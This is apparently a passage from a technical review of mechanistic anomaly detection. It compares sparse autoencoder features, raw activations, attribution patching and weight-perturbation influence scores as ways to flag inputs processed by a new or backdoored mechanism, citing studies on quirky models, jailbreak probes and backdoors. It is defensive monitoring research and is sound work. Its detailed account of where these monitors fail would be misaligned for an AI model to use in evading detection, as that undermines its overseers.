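The raw activations contained the information needed to flag the new input. If many trusted points were tightly clustered around the four positions, the local outlier factor would flag $(1, 1)$ because it lies in the gap between clusters. But finding such gaps is much harder in 4,096 dimensions, and the SAE reduces the problem to checking whether a feature has been active before.

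That check works less well when the trusted set is small. Suppose 10,000 features are each active on one normal input in 1,000, independently of one another. A normal test input will have about ten active features. With 1,000 trusted inputs, each feature has a 37% chance of being inactive on all of them. So a normal test input will have, on average, nearly four active features that were never active on the trusted set, and an anomaly that activates one more will barely stand out. With 10,000 trusted inputs, that average falls below 0.001.

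The count also treats a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. If the trusted set mentioned neither the bridge nor those landmarks, a text about Alcatraz could add to the count. Setting weak activations to zero should help, and they observed that this can make features more specific without much increase in reconstruction error.

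### What if the dictionary has no entry for the anomaly?

An SAE learns its dictionary of features from data. If the data contain no examples of an anomaly, training does not reward learning a feature for it, and the count of newly active features may stay at zero. This is a serious objection because the most important anomalies are often ones nobody has seen before.

If we remove the diagonal feature from the example, the SAE has to represent $(1, 1)$ with a feature along one of the axes, and reconstructs it as either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. Trusted inputs also activate these features, so the count is zero, and the new point's diagonal Mahalanobis distance is again only 1.33. But its squared reconstruction error is 1, compared with 0 for trusted inputs. So one response to the objection is to look for inputs that the SAE reconstructs unusually badly.

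However, poor reconstruction of unfamiliar activations is little reason to prefer a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses activations through a narrow middle layer, also reconstructs them badly and is simpler to train. The two discard different information, and it isn't clear which one's reconstruction error is the better sign of an unusual mechanism. In practice, SAEs also have substantial error on normal inputs, so an anomaly must add enough error to be detectable.

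The objection is weaker when the dictionary comes from much broader data than the trusted set. An SAE trained on general text can have many features that never activate on a thousand arithmetic questions. Templeton and colleagues found features related to backdoors in code, deception and power-seeking, although they caution against reading too much into this, since a model can know about lies without lying. A text about fraud could activate a deception feature while the model works normally. Broad training data also doesn't help much if fine-tuning has created a new mechanism with its own direction, because that mechanism didn't exist in the base model the SAE was trained on.

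Another response is to train the SAE on the untrusted data too, which doesn't require knowing which inputs are anomalous. The SAE can then learn a feature for the anomaly, and comparison with the trusted data shows that this feature is not normally active. Similarly, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread oversampled biology data when training some of their SAEs, to get better features for classifying biology-related text.

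This only works if the untrusted data are available in advance, so it can't catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. The anomaly also has to be common enough to affect training. A feature that is active on one token in ten million improves only that token's reconstruction, and the training loss averages over all tokens. Unless the improvement is enormous, training will use the feature for something more common.

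The designer can also look for new combinations of familiar features. In the example without the diagonal feature, suppose we set $k = 2$. The SAE now represents $(1, 1)$ using the features along both positive axes, each with strength 1. All three scores miss this anomaly because both features are familiar, their strengths are normal and the reconstruction is perfect. But no trusted input activates both features at once, so a score based on pairs of features would detect it.

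In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested a version of this idea by trying to detect requests outside a language model's deployment domain, using only examples from inside it. For each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they averaged the SAE features over tokens, removed those that are very common in general text and kept the ten strongest. They then checked how many of these had appeared in the in-domain examples. This gave a mean AUROC of 0.845 over 12 pairs of in-domain and out-of-domain data. Checking pairs of features from adjacent layers instead raised the mean to 0.916, and checking sequences of three gave 0.913.

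So familiar features did occur in unfamiliar combinations, and these combinations helped detection. But with about 16,000 features per layer, two adjacent layers have over 250 million possible pairs, and a finite set of examples will contain only a small fraction of them. Shaheen and Mendelson note that a list of observed combinations also accumulates many that occurred by chance. Their main method therefore estimates how likely each feature is to follow another and gives unseen pairs a small positive probability.

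The smaller model did much worse on CLINC150, a dataset of user requests with 150 narrow intents, such as banking queries and authentication problems. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features were too coarse, so many different intents activated overlapping sets. They mostly compared their method with a likelihood ratio between the original model and a version fine-tuned on the domain, and that comparison doesn't show whether raw activations would have worked as well. A change of topic is also a kind of novelty that can leave the mechanism unchanged.

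### SAE features with labelled examples

Much of the evidence on whether SAE features are more useful than raw activations comes from supervised probing. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internals with labelled examples of what it should detect. SAE features could help if they turn a complicated pattern in the activations into one or two clearly relevant numbers, giving the probe less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns.

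Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

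The researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test result. They didn't just look for the highest test score because, with many SAEs tried, some would score well by chance. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC would fall slightly.

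Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5% and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave the SAE probes a meaningful advantage on average. On eight further test sets with altered inputs, the SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

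A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The feature detected the English expression rather than the concept, so an anomaly detector using such features could treat a familiar idea in another language as new.

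How the probes combined tokens also mattered. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's maximum over all the tokens raised this to 19.6%. But when the raw-activation probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of tokens, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern: promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

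Taking each feature's maximum over the tokens may still be useful without labels. If a feature is strongly active on only one of 500 tokens, the maximum keeps its full strength, while averaging divides it by 500. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate worked poorly for Kantamneni and colleagues, probably because a single coordinate has no particular meaning. They also learned how to weight the tokens for raw activations, but that required labels.

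SAE features did better than raw activations in one case where many of the labels were wrong. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and about 25% of its labels differed from the majority vote of three large language models. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. On the sentences where the label and the vote differed, this feature matched the corrected labels much better than a logistic regression trained on raw activations did. The SAE was trained without the labels, so label errors couldn't distort the feature, although the researchers did use the labels to find it.

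Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similarly negative results in March 2025 for detecting prompts that seek help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

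A linear probe on raw activations scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single SAE feature did clearly worse. With around 20 features, SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they still did worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

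Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see whether it preserved the relevant information. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The part that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore mattered much more on unfamiliar prompts, which is a problem for a method meant to detect unusual inputs. The reconstruction error might reveal some of what the features lose, but we can't tell from the probe results whether it does.

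The same project gives some evidence on training an SAE with untrusted data. When Smith and colleagues added the prompts used for the probes to the SAE's fine-tuning data, the results didn't change significantly. The SAE may have learned no useful feature for harmful intent even when the data contained examples of it. Smith and colleagues suggest possible explanations, including that the SAE's dictionary lacks an important direction or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

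Smith and colleagues' comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. Inspecting the SAE features early on revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks. They removed such shortcuts from the data, which presumably helped the raw-activation probe as well.

The main counterexample comes from a commercial system. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Goodfire trained some probes on SAE features and others on raw activations, both from Llama 3.1 8B. For privacy reasons, it trained them on synthetic messages, then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which found considerably more of the personal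 data in real messages than the raw-activation probes did.

Goodfire was surprised by this, given the earlier results, and suggests that the change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than the shifts in previous studies. Its SAE was also smaller, with 32,768 features, and larger dictionaries tend to split a concept into narrower features that may not generalise as well. The large amount of Japanese text may also have contributed, since the SAE probes did not beat the raw-activation probes on English data alone. This is the developer's own report on one task. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes or better, depending on how strictly a match was defined.

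### Why results with labels carry over only partly

In supervised probing, a linear probe can use the labels to find the direction in the activations that matters and discount thousands of others. An anomaly detector has only normal examples, so its scoring rule must fix in advance how much weight each possible departure from them gets. A representation that separates the relevant change from the rest could help the detector a great deal, even if it made no difference to a probe. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Smith and colleagues therefore don't rule out an advantage for SAE features in anomaly detection.

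But Goodfire's positive result doesn't establish one either. Its probes also used labels to learn which features to use. Without labels, a score has to combine all the features, and most of those active on a given input are unrelated to any anomaly. Suppose we have 10,000 independent features, each with variance 1 on normal data. Their contributions to the squared diagonal Mahalanobis distance add up to 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 141 if they are Gaussian. A single feature that departs by 10 standard deviations adds only about 100. A probe could detect this departure almost perfectly, but in the distance it would be hard to tell apart from normal variation. Real SAE features are far from Gaussian and often have heavier tails, which increases that variation.

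The information an SAE loses matters with or without labels. If the SAE gives two inputs the same features, no scoring rule applied to those features can distinguish them.

### Tests without labelled anomalies

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared SAE features with raw activations in a setting closer to anomaly detection. They trained top-k SAEs on several layers of two image classifiers, using only ImageNet photographs. To score a new image, they calculated the cosine similarity between its features and the average features of the class the classifier predicted, then averaged the similarities across layers. A low score marked the image as unfamiliar.

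The test used eight collections of unfamiliar images, including textures, handwritten digits and medical scans. The table gives average results, with AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1. The false acceptance rate is the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

| Classifier | Method | AUROC | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | SAE features | 0.924 | 26.4% |
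| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | 0.894 | 35.2% |
| Vision transformer | Nearest neighbours, raw activations | 0.874 | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50 | SAE features | 0.896 | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | 0.740 | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours, raw activations | 0.872 | 34.1% |

Of the eight methods tested, the SAE method had the highest average AUROC on both classifiers. On ResNet-50, though, it was only 0.003 ahead of the next-best method, which had a slightly lower false acceptance rate.

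It's less clear that the SAE is the reason for the better results. The method differs from the Mahalanobis distance in its scoring rule as well as its representation. It uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, and Müller and Hein had already shown that removing length improves the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations from image classifiers. The SAE method also combines several layers. When Karmacharya and colleagues added intermediate layers to the nearest-neighbour method too, it improved by more than the SAE method did. They say the SAE method still performs better in absolute terms, but the nearest-neighbour scores they cite appear to come from the final layer alone. A cleaner test would apply the same cosine rule to raw activations from the same layers.

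The best SAEs in this study were also not very sparse. Performance improved as the number of active features increased, and levelled off only at about 448, which is more than half the number of coordinates (768) in the vision transformer's activation vectors. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise got better probes from SAEs with more active features. If sparsity were the main source of the advantage, we would expect very sparse dictionaries to do better than they did.

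The method relies on labelled classes, like Müller and Hein's, so transferring it to language models would take some work. EleutherAI's two scores need only the trusted set, and on quirky versions of Llama they performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

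## The case for attributions and gradients

Unlike raw activations and sparse autoencoder features, attributions estimate which parts of a model's internal state affect its output. The case for scoring them is that a change of mechanism is a change in what affects the output, which may be hard to see from the internal state alone.

EleutherAI suggested that a quirky model might compute both Alice's answer and Bob's answer for every prompt and pick one at the end. The same features might then be active whichever name appears, but changing the ones behind Alice's answer would affect the output only when the model picks that answer.

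### Two answers and a switch

The earlier toy model, $y = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$, works this way. When the switch $s$ flips from 1 to 0, only one coordinate of the state changes, but the output stops depending on $a$ and starts depending on $b$.

Normal variation elsewhere in the state can hide the change, as it can with sparse autoencoder features. Suppose the state has 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, and the flip moves one of them by five standard deviations. This adds 25 to a squared Mahalanobis distance that averages 4,096 on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91, so the AUROC is only about 0.58. Suppose instead that the detector scores 32 effects, one for each attention head in a layer, and the flip moves two of them by five standard deviations each. This adds 50 to a squared distance that averages 32, with a standard deviation of 8, so the AUROC is above 0.99.

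Most of this improvement comes from scoring fewer numbers. A detector that scored just 32 coordinates of the state, including the switch, would reach about 0.96. But in a real model the designer wouldn't know which 32 to keep. Attributions help narrow the choice, because a part of the state that doesn't affect the output gets an attribution near zero.

In the toy model, seeing an effect of $b$ is more informative than seeing no effect of $a$. On trusted inputs, replacing $a$ with its trusted average $\bar a$ changes the output by $\bar a - a$, which is small whenever $a$ is near its average, so a missing effect of $a$ is not unusual. But $b$ has no effect on any trusted input, so any effect of $b$ is new.

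The effect of the switch itself is less useful. Resetting $s$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $a - b$, which is zero when the two answers agree. These cases are the closest to Christiano's diamond, and in them a detector has to rely on the separate effects of $a$ and $b$. Johnston and colleagues based their intuition for attributions on cases where Alice and Bob disagree and an intervention inside the model might switch its output from Bob's answer to Alice's.

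### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure an effect is activation patching, which replaces one activation, reruns the rest of the model and records how the output changes. Let $S$ be a score computed from the output, $n$ an activation vector and $n'$ its replacement. The effect is

$$I = S(n') - S(n)$$

Each replacement needs its own forward pass, and a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to replace (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

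Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. We can expand the score around the original activation:

$$S(n') = S(n) + (n'-n)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial n} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Dropping the higher-order terms gives

$$\hat I = (n'-n)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial n}$$

The estimated effect is the change in activation times the gradient of the output score. One backward pass, from the output back through the layers, computes the gradient for every activation. The method also needs a forward pass on the input and another on the prompt that supplies the replacements. If the replacements are fixed averages, new inputs don't need the second forward pass.

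In the toy model, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $a$ is $s$, so the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ is $(\bar a - a)s$. The estimate is exact because $y$ is linear in $a$.

### The variants EleutherAI tried

Johnston and colleagues believe they were the first to use attribution patching for this kind of detection. Their output score was the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". They patched each attention head separately, which gave a vector of effects for each layer.

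Their simplest variant is mean ablation, which replaces a head's output $o_h$ with its average $\mu_h$. If $g_h$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $o_h$, the estimated effect is $(\mu_h - o_h)^\top g_h$. However, the average may be a value the head never produces. Kramár and colleagues take replacements from real reference prompts, which rules out mean ablation. But a detector has no matching normal prompt for each new case, so an average is a practical substitute.

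A second variant splits each head's effect along its top ten principal components. For a component with direction $v_k$, the estimated effect is

$$-\left(v_k^\top(o_h - \mu_h)\right)\left(v_k^\top g_h\right)$$

If we used all the components, these effects would add up to the mean-ablation effect. Splitting that total by component helps when the effects cancel. For example, a head with effects of $+2$ and $-2$ along two components has a mean-ablation effect of zero, just like a head that does nothing.

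The gradient norm, $\lVert g_h \rVert$, measures only how sensitive the score is to the head and leaves out the change in activation. In the toy model, the gradient norms for $a$ and $b$ go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ when the switch flips, whatever values $a$ and $b$ have. Real models don't have such clean switches, though, and gradient norms did worse on average than the other attribution variants in EleutherAI's offline tests.

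Probe shift uses a linear probe trained to predict the model's output from the activations at an intermediate layer. EleutherAI estimated how interventions in earlier layers affected the model's output and the probe's prediction, and took the difference between the two effects. Suppose the probe in the toy model has learned to read $a$, which always equals the output on trusted inputs. If $a = b = 3$, replacing $a$ with 0 changes the probe's prediction by $-3$ on both trusted and anomalous inputs, and replacing $b$ with 0 never changes it. The differences for $a$ and $b$ are therefore $(0, 0)$ on the trusted input and $(3, -3)$ on the anomalous one.

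In this example, the differences stay at zero on every trusted input, even when $a$ varies, so they filter out harmless variation that mean-ablation effects would retain. The flip would not show up in effects on the probe alone. Johnston and colleagues describe the method slightly differently, as estimating how much interventions can reduce the probe's accuracy.

Any of these variants can also detect the cue instead of the faulty rule. In EleutherAI's plots for the city-population questions, the first layer's mean-ablation effects varied much more on anomalous cases than on normal ones. EleutherAI thought that interventions there might remove the "Bob" label, but hadn't checked. If so, the effects would show that the name matters to the output, but not how the model applies Bob's rule.

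### Effects along connections

A head's total effect can hide a change in where its influence goes. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of one component on the output through one later component. If $o_A$ is the output of component $A$, $o_A'$ its replacement and $i_B$ the input to component $B$, the estimate is

$$\Delta S = (o_A' - o_A)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial i_B}$$

This works because $B$ reads from the residual stream, to which $A$ has added its output. Replacing $A$'s contribution only in what $B$ reads changes $B$'s input by $o_A' - o_A$, and the gradient estimates the effect of that change. Adding up the estimates for all later components, plus $A$'s direct contribution to the logits, gives $A$'s total effect. If $A$ has an effect of $+2$ through one component and $-2$ through another, the estimates show both effects separately, although the total is zero.

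EleutherAI used this method on quirky versions of Mistral 7B, including MLPs as well as attention heads. They replaced activations from each Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt. On several datasets, the connection from MLP 30 to MLP 31 seemed to play a large role in switching behaviour. Patching only attention heads could not have revealed this connection, because both ends are MLPs.

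These are the MLPs in the model's last two layers, so the result fits the model choosing between two answers at the end. It also fits a simpler explanation, in which earlier layers choose and the last two turn the choice into "Yes" or "No". Patching in Bob's activations would change the output in either case.

The experiment also needed known anomalous examples to supply the replacements, so it isn't an anomaly detector. EleutherAI treated it as a test of whether some part of the network is involved in the switching. A detector could use trusted averages as replacements, but it would have to handle a very long vector, because a model with 32 layers, each containing 32 attention heads and one MLP, has over 500,000 connections from earlier to later components.

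### When the linear estimate is wrong

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compares the estimated effects of connections with their true effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was fairly weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects.

One cause of error is saturation, where the output of a function has levelled off. Suppose an activation of 6 passes through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and we replace it with $-6$. The sigmoid's output falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of $-0.995$. But the sigmoid's gradient at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of only $-0.03$.

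A switch that is fully on or off is saturated in this way, so attribution patching tends to miss the effect of changing it. But it can still estimate the effects of the answers the switch selects between. If $s$ is 0.998 in the toy model, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 0.998, no matter how flat the function that produced $s$ is.

Kramár and colleagues found that the linear approximation missed many effects in the queries and keys of attention heads, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to. They fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly after each replacement and using the approximation only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

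A different error arises when effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation affects the output by $+1$ directly and by $-0.95$ through later layers, so its true effect is $0.05$. If the approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the total becomes $0.0025$, which is twenty times too small. To address this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up such cancellations, and combine the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

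*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses gradients at intermediate points between the original and replacement activations. In the sigmoid example, if we split the interval from 6 to $-6$ into five equal parts and average the gradients at their midpoints, the estimated change is $-1.005$, very close to the true value. In the paper's tests on connections, this approach often identified better circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular tasks, than ordinary edge attribution patching. On some tasks, true activation patching was still better than both.

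Attribution patching's estimates can be useful even when they are inaccurate. Syed and colleagues used them to rank connections by importance, and on two of three tasks this was better than a slower method based on true patching at recovering circuits that researchers had already identified. An anomaly detector arguably needs even less accuracy, because it compares estimates for a new case with estimates for trusted cases. If attribution patching always overestimates an effect by a factor of two, the Mahalanobis distance doesn't change, because it adjusts for scale. The serious errors are those that make two mechanisms look alike, such as missing an effect that only one of them has.

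### Choosing an output and paying for its gradient

Attribution patching needs a single number to attribute. For yes-or-no questions, the obvious choice is the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, which also doesn't saturate as a probability does. If only these two answers are possible and the difference is 7, the probability of "Yes" is 0.999, and its gradient is less than a thousandth of the gradient of the logit difference.

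Free text has no such obvious choice. A designer could use the log-probability of the whole response, but this adds up contributions from every token, including many that affect only grammar or phrasing. If the choice between mechanisms affects one token in a hundred, the other ninety-nine may hide the effect. Attributing a single important token would help, but the designer would have to know which one.

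Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching doesn't work with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how much an intervention changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when nothing has changed. Its gradient there is also zero, so every attribution would be zero.

Computing gradients also takes more computation than reading activations. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so producing and scoring a yes-or-no answer with mean ablation takes roughly three times as much as producing it alone. Probe shift takes more still, because the gradient of each probe's prediction needs its own backward pass through the layers before the probe. With a probe at each of 32 layers, this adds up to about 16 full backward passes.

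A designer could save computation by first running a detector that needs little of it, then calculating attributions only for the cases it flags. This could reduce false alarms, but it couldn't catch changes of mechanism that the first detector misses. That detector is most likely to miss changes that are faint in the model's internal state, which may be the changes that attributions are useful for revealing.

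### Attributions between learned features

Researchers can attribute the output to learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, instead of to attention heads and MLPs. They often use a transcoder, which has a similar sparse dictionary but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP in the model.

Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, active transcoder features and output logits. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the connection from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ as

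$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the path between the two features on this prompt. To calculate the weight, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, which makes the path linear. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders avoids the linear approximation to the MLPs, but the transcoders imitate them imperfectly. If a mechanism changes which tokens a head attends to, the graph may show different connections but not what changed the attention.

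Researchers mostly use attribution graphs to explain individual outputs. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), for example, studies features that represent what fine-tuning for reasoning changed in a model. One of its graphs traces the word "Wait", which the model produces when it is about to reconsider its reasoning. The largest contributions to that output came from the new features that promote such words. The approach could therefore help with mechanisms that fine-tuning creates, which a dictionary trained on the base model may lack. But the graph covers only one chosen word, and the paper doesn't test whether graphs can flag unusual cases.

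Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing detection in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, where they used attribution graphs to predict whether individual steps in a model's written reasoning were correct. They replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active on a token. At the end of each reasoning step, they computed a graph for the most likely next tokens, using enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. This is one way to choose which outputs to attribute in free text, although it covers only one position.

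They kept the most influential parts of each graph and summarised them as a list of measurements. These included the number of active features in each layer, how active and influential the features were, how densely they were connected, and how confident the model was about the next token. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

The researchers tested the classifier on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For the first two, they kept only steps where a larger language model and a program agreed on whether the step was correct. For GSM8K, the language model alone supplied the labels. The table compares the AUROC of the graph classifier with that of two probes on raw activations and the best method that used only output probabilities or logits.

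| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph classifier | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Small neural network on raw activations | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Best output-based method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The graph classifier clearly outperformed the activation probes, but the probes were weak baselines. Each used activations from a single layer, averaged over the tokens in the step. On the logic and GSM8K datasets, layer 0 did best on validation data, and it holds the token embeddings, which the model has barely begun to process. The graph measurements cover every layer and include the model's confidence, so a fairer test would also give a probe information from all the layers.

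The type of classifier doesn't explain the gap, since logistic regression on the graph measurements scored between 0.738 and 0.895. It is less clear whether the attributions explain it. Zhao and colleagues removed one group of measurements at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic. Removing the measurements of how the graph is connected lowered the AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those of feature activity and influence lowered it to 0.883, the largest drop. The latter group includes both attributions and plain feature activations, so the test doesn't separate their contributions.

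The classifier also raised many false alarms. To catch 95% of arithmetic errors, it had to flag 37% of the correct steps. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so out of 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of 120 errors and wrongly flag about 3,660 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a scientific tool because it takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods based on activations or outputs.

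In two cases, the researchers used the graphs to help correct a mistake. In the first, the model was evaluating $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$. It added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer. In the second case, they corrected the error by strengthening a multiplication feature. So researchers can use the graphs to find features that affect an error, at least in selected examples.

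An incorrect step doesn't necessarily involve a new mechanism, however, since a model can make mistakes while working in its usual way. The classifiers also transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, and one trained on logic scored 0.444, worse than guessing. Training on all three datasets together restored most of the performance. A detector without labels might flag such differences between tasks as changes of mechanism.

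Using these measurements without labels poses another problem. When Zhao and colleagues plotted them along two principal components, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. If the full set of measurements shows the same pattern, a Mahalanobis detector fitted only to correct steps would score many errors as ordinary.

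## The case for comparing dependence on the model's parameters

Attribution patching estimates how a model's output depends on its activations. Keenan and colleagues instead test how it depends on the parameters. They slightly perturb the weights and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. If the new input relies on a different mechanism, its loss should change independently of those on the trusted inputs.

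They present this as measuring how far the trusted examples can explain the output. They call the method functional attribution, but it attributes an output to other inputs, whereas attribution patching attributes it to attention heads and other internal parts. A low score can indicate that the model treats an input differently from the trusted ones, but not where in the model the difference lies.

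### Influence without a Hessian

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point were given slightly more or less weight. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives both the classical formula and a version better suited to neural networks.

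Suppose training minimises $\sum_i \beta_i \ell_i(w)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and every $\beta_i$ is 1, and it ends at weights $w^*$. If we raise $\beta_i$ slightly, the best weights shift in proportion to $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around $w^*$. The loss $\ell$ on another input therefore changes at the rate

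$$-\nabla \ell(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

A negative value means that giving example $i$ more weight would reduce the loss on the other input.

For a model with eight billion parameters, $H$ has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. It usually has no inverse either, because many changes to the weights leave the loss as it was. Kreer and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the single point $w^*$ with a probability distribution over weights, in which weights with a lower total loss are more likely. The average of $\ell$ under this distribution also depends on $\beta_i$, and differentiating it gives

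$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\partial \beta_i} = \mathbb{E}[\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] - \mathbb{E}[\ell\,\ell_i] = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell)$$

We can therefore estimate influence by sampling weights and checking whether the two losses move together.

To test this, Kreer and colleagues retrained image classifiers on random subsets of their data. The covariances predicted the resulting losses about as well as the best approximation to the classical formula. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the covariances did worse than that approximation, which Kreer and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of sampling.

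The covariance is defined for any two inputs, whether or not the model was trained on them. A high covariance means that the model's performance on both inputs depends on the same parameters. Keenan and colleagues take their trusted inputs from data outside the training set, so a high covariance doesn't imply that the model learned its answer from a trusted example.

### From perturbed weights to a score

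The sampler starts at the trained weights and repeatedly applies the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\beta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size and $\eta_t$ is random noise. $L$ is the loss on a separate set of clean inputs, which the sampler estimates from a small batch at each step. Its gradient steers the weights towards values that still work on normal inputs, and the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards $w^*$. The noise makes them wander instead of settling down.

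At each step, Keenan and colleagues run the perturbed model on every trusted and test input and record its loss on the original model's answer. This answer is the predicted class for a classifier and the generated text for a language model, in which case they average the loss over the text's tokens. Using the model's own answer means they don't need to know the correct one. It also suits anomaly detection, which is about what produced the model's actual output.

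Suppose the losses on a trusted input under four perturbed models are 1, 3, 2 and 4. A new input with losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, while one with losses of 3, 1, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0. Keenan and colleagues mostly use correlation instead of covariance, because an input whose loss varies widely can have a large covariance with many others. Classical influence scores have a related weakness. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they often rank outliers and mislabelled examples as the most influential.

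For language models, the score is the new input's average correlation with the trusted set, and a low average marks an anomaly. This works less well for a classifier, because a normal picture of an aeroplane may have little in common with trusted pictures of cats. In two variants for classifiers, Keenan and colleagues therefore compare the input with each class separately and keep the best match.

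One of these variants uses the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises differences in the size of the losses. In the example, it gives the input with losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8 a score of 0.4 instead of 1. The penalty can help because perturbations often raise the loss more on backdoored inputs than on clean ones. But the score then partly reflects how fragile the answer is, not just whether it relies on a different mechanism.

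### Sharp and flat directions

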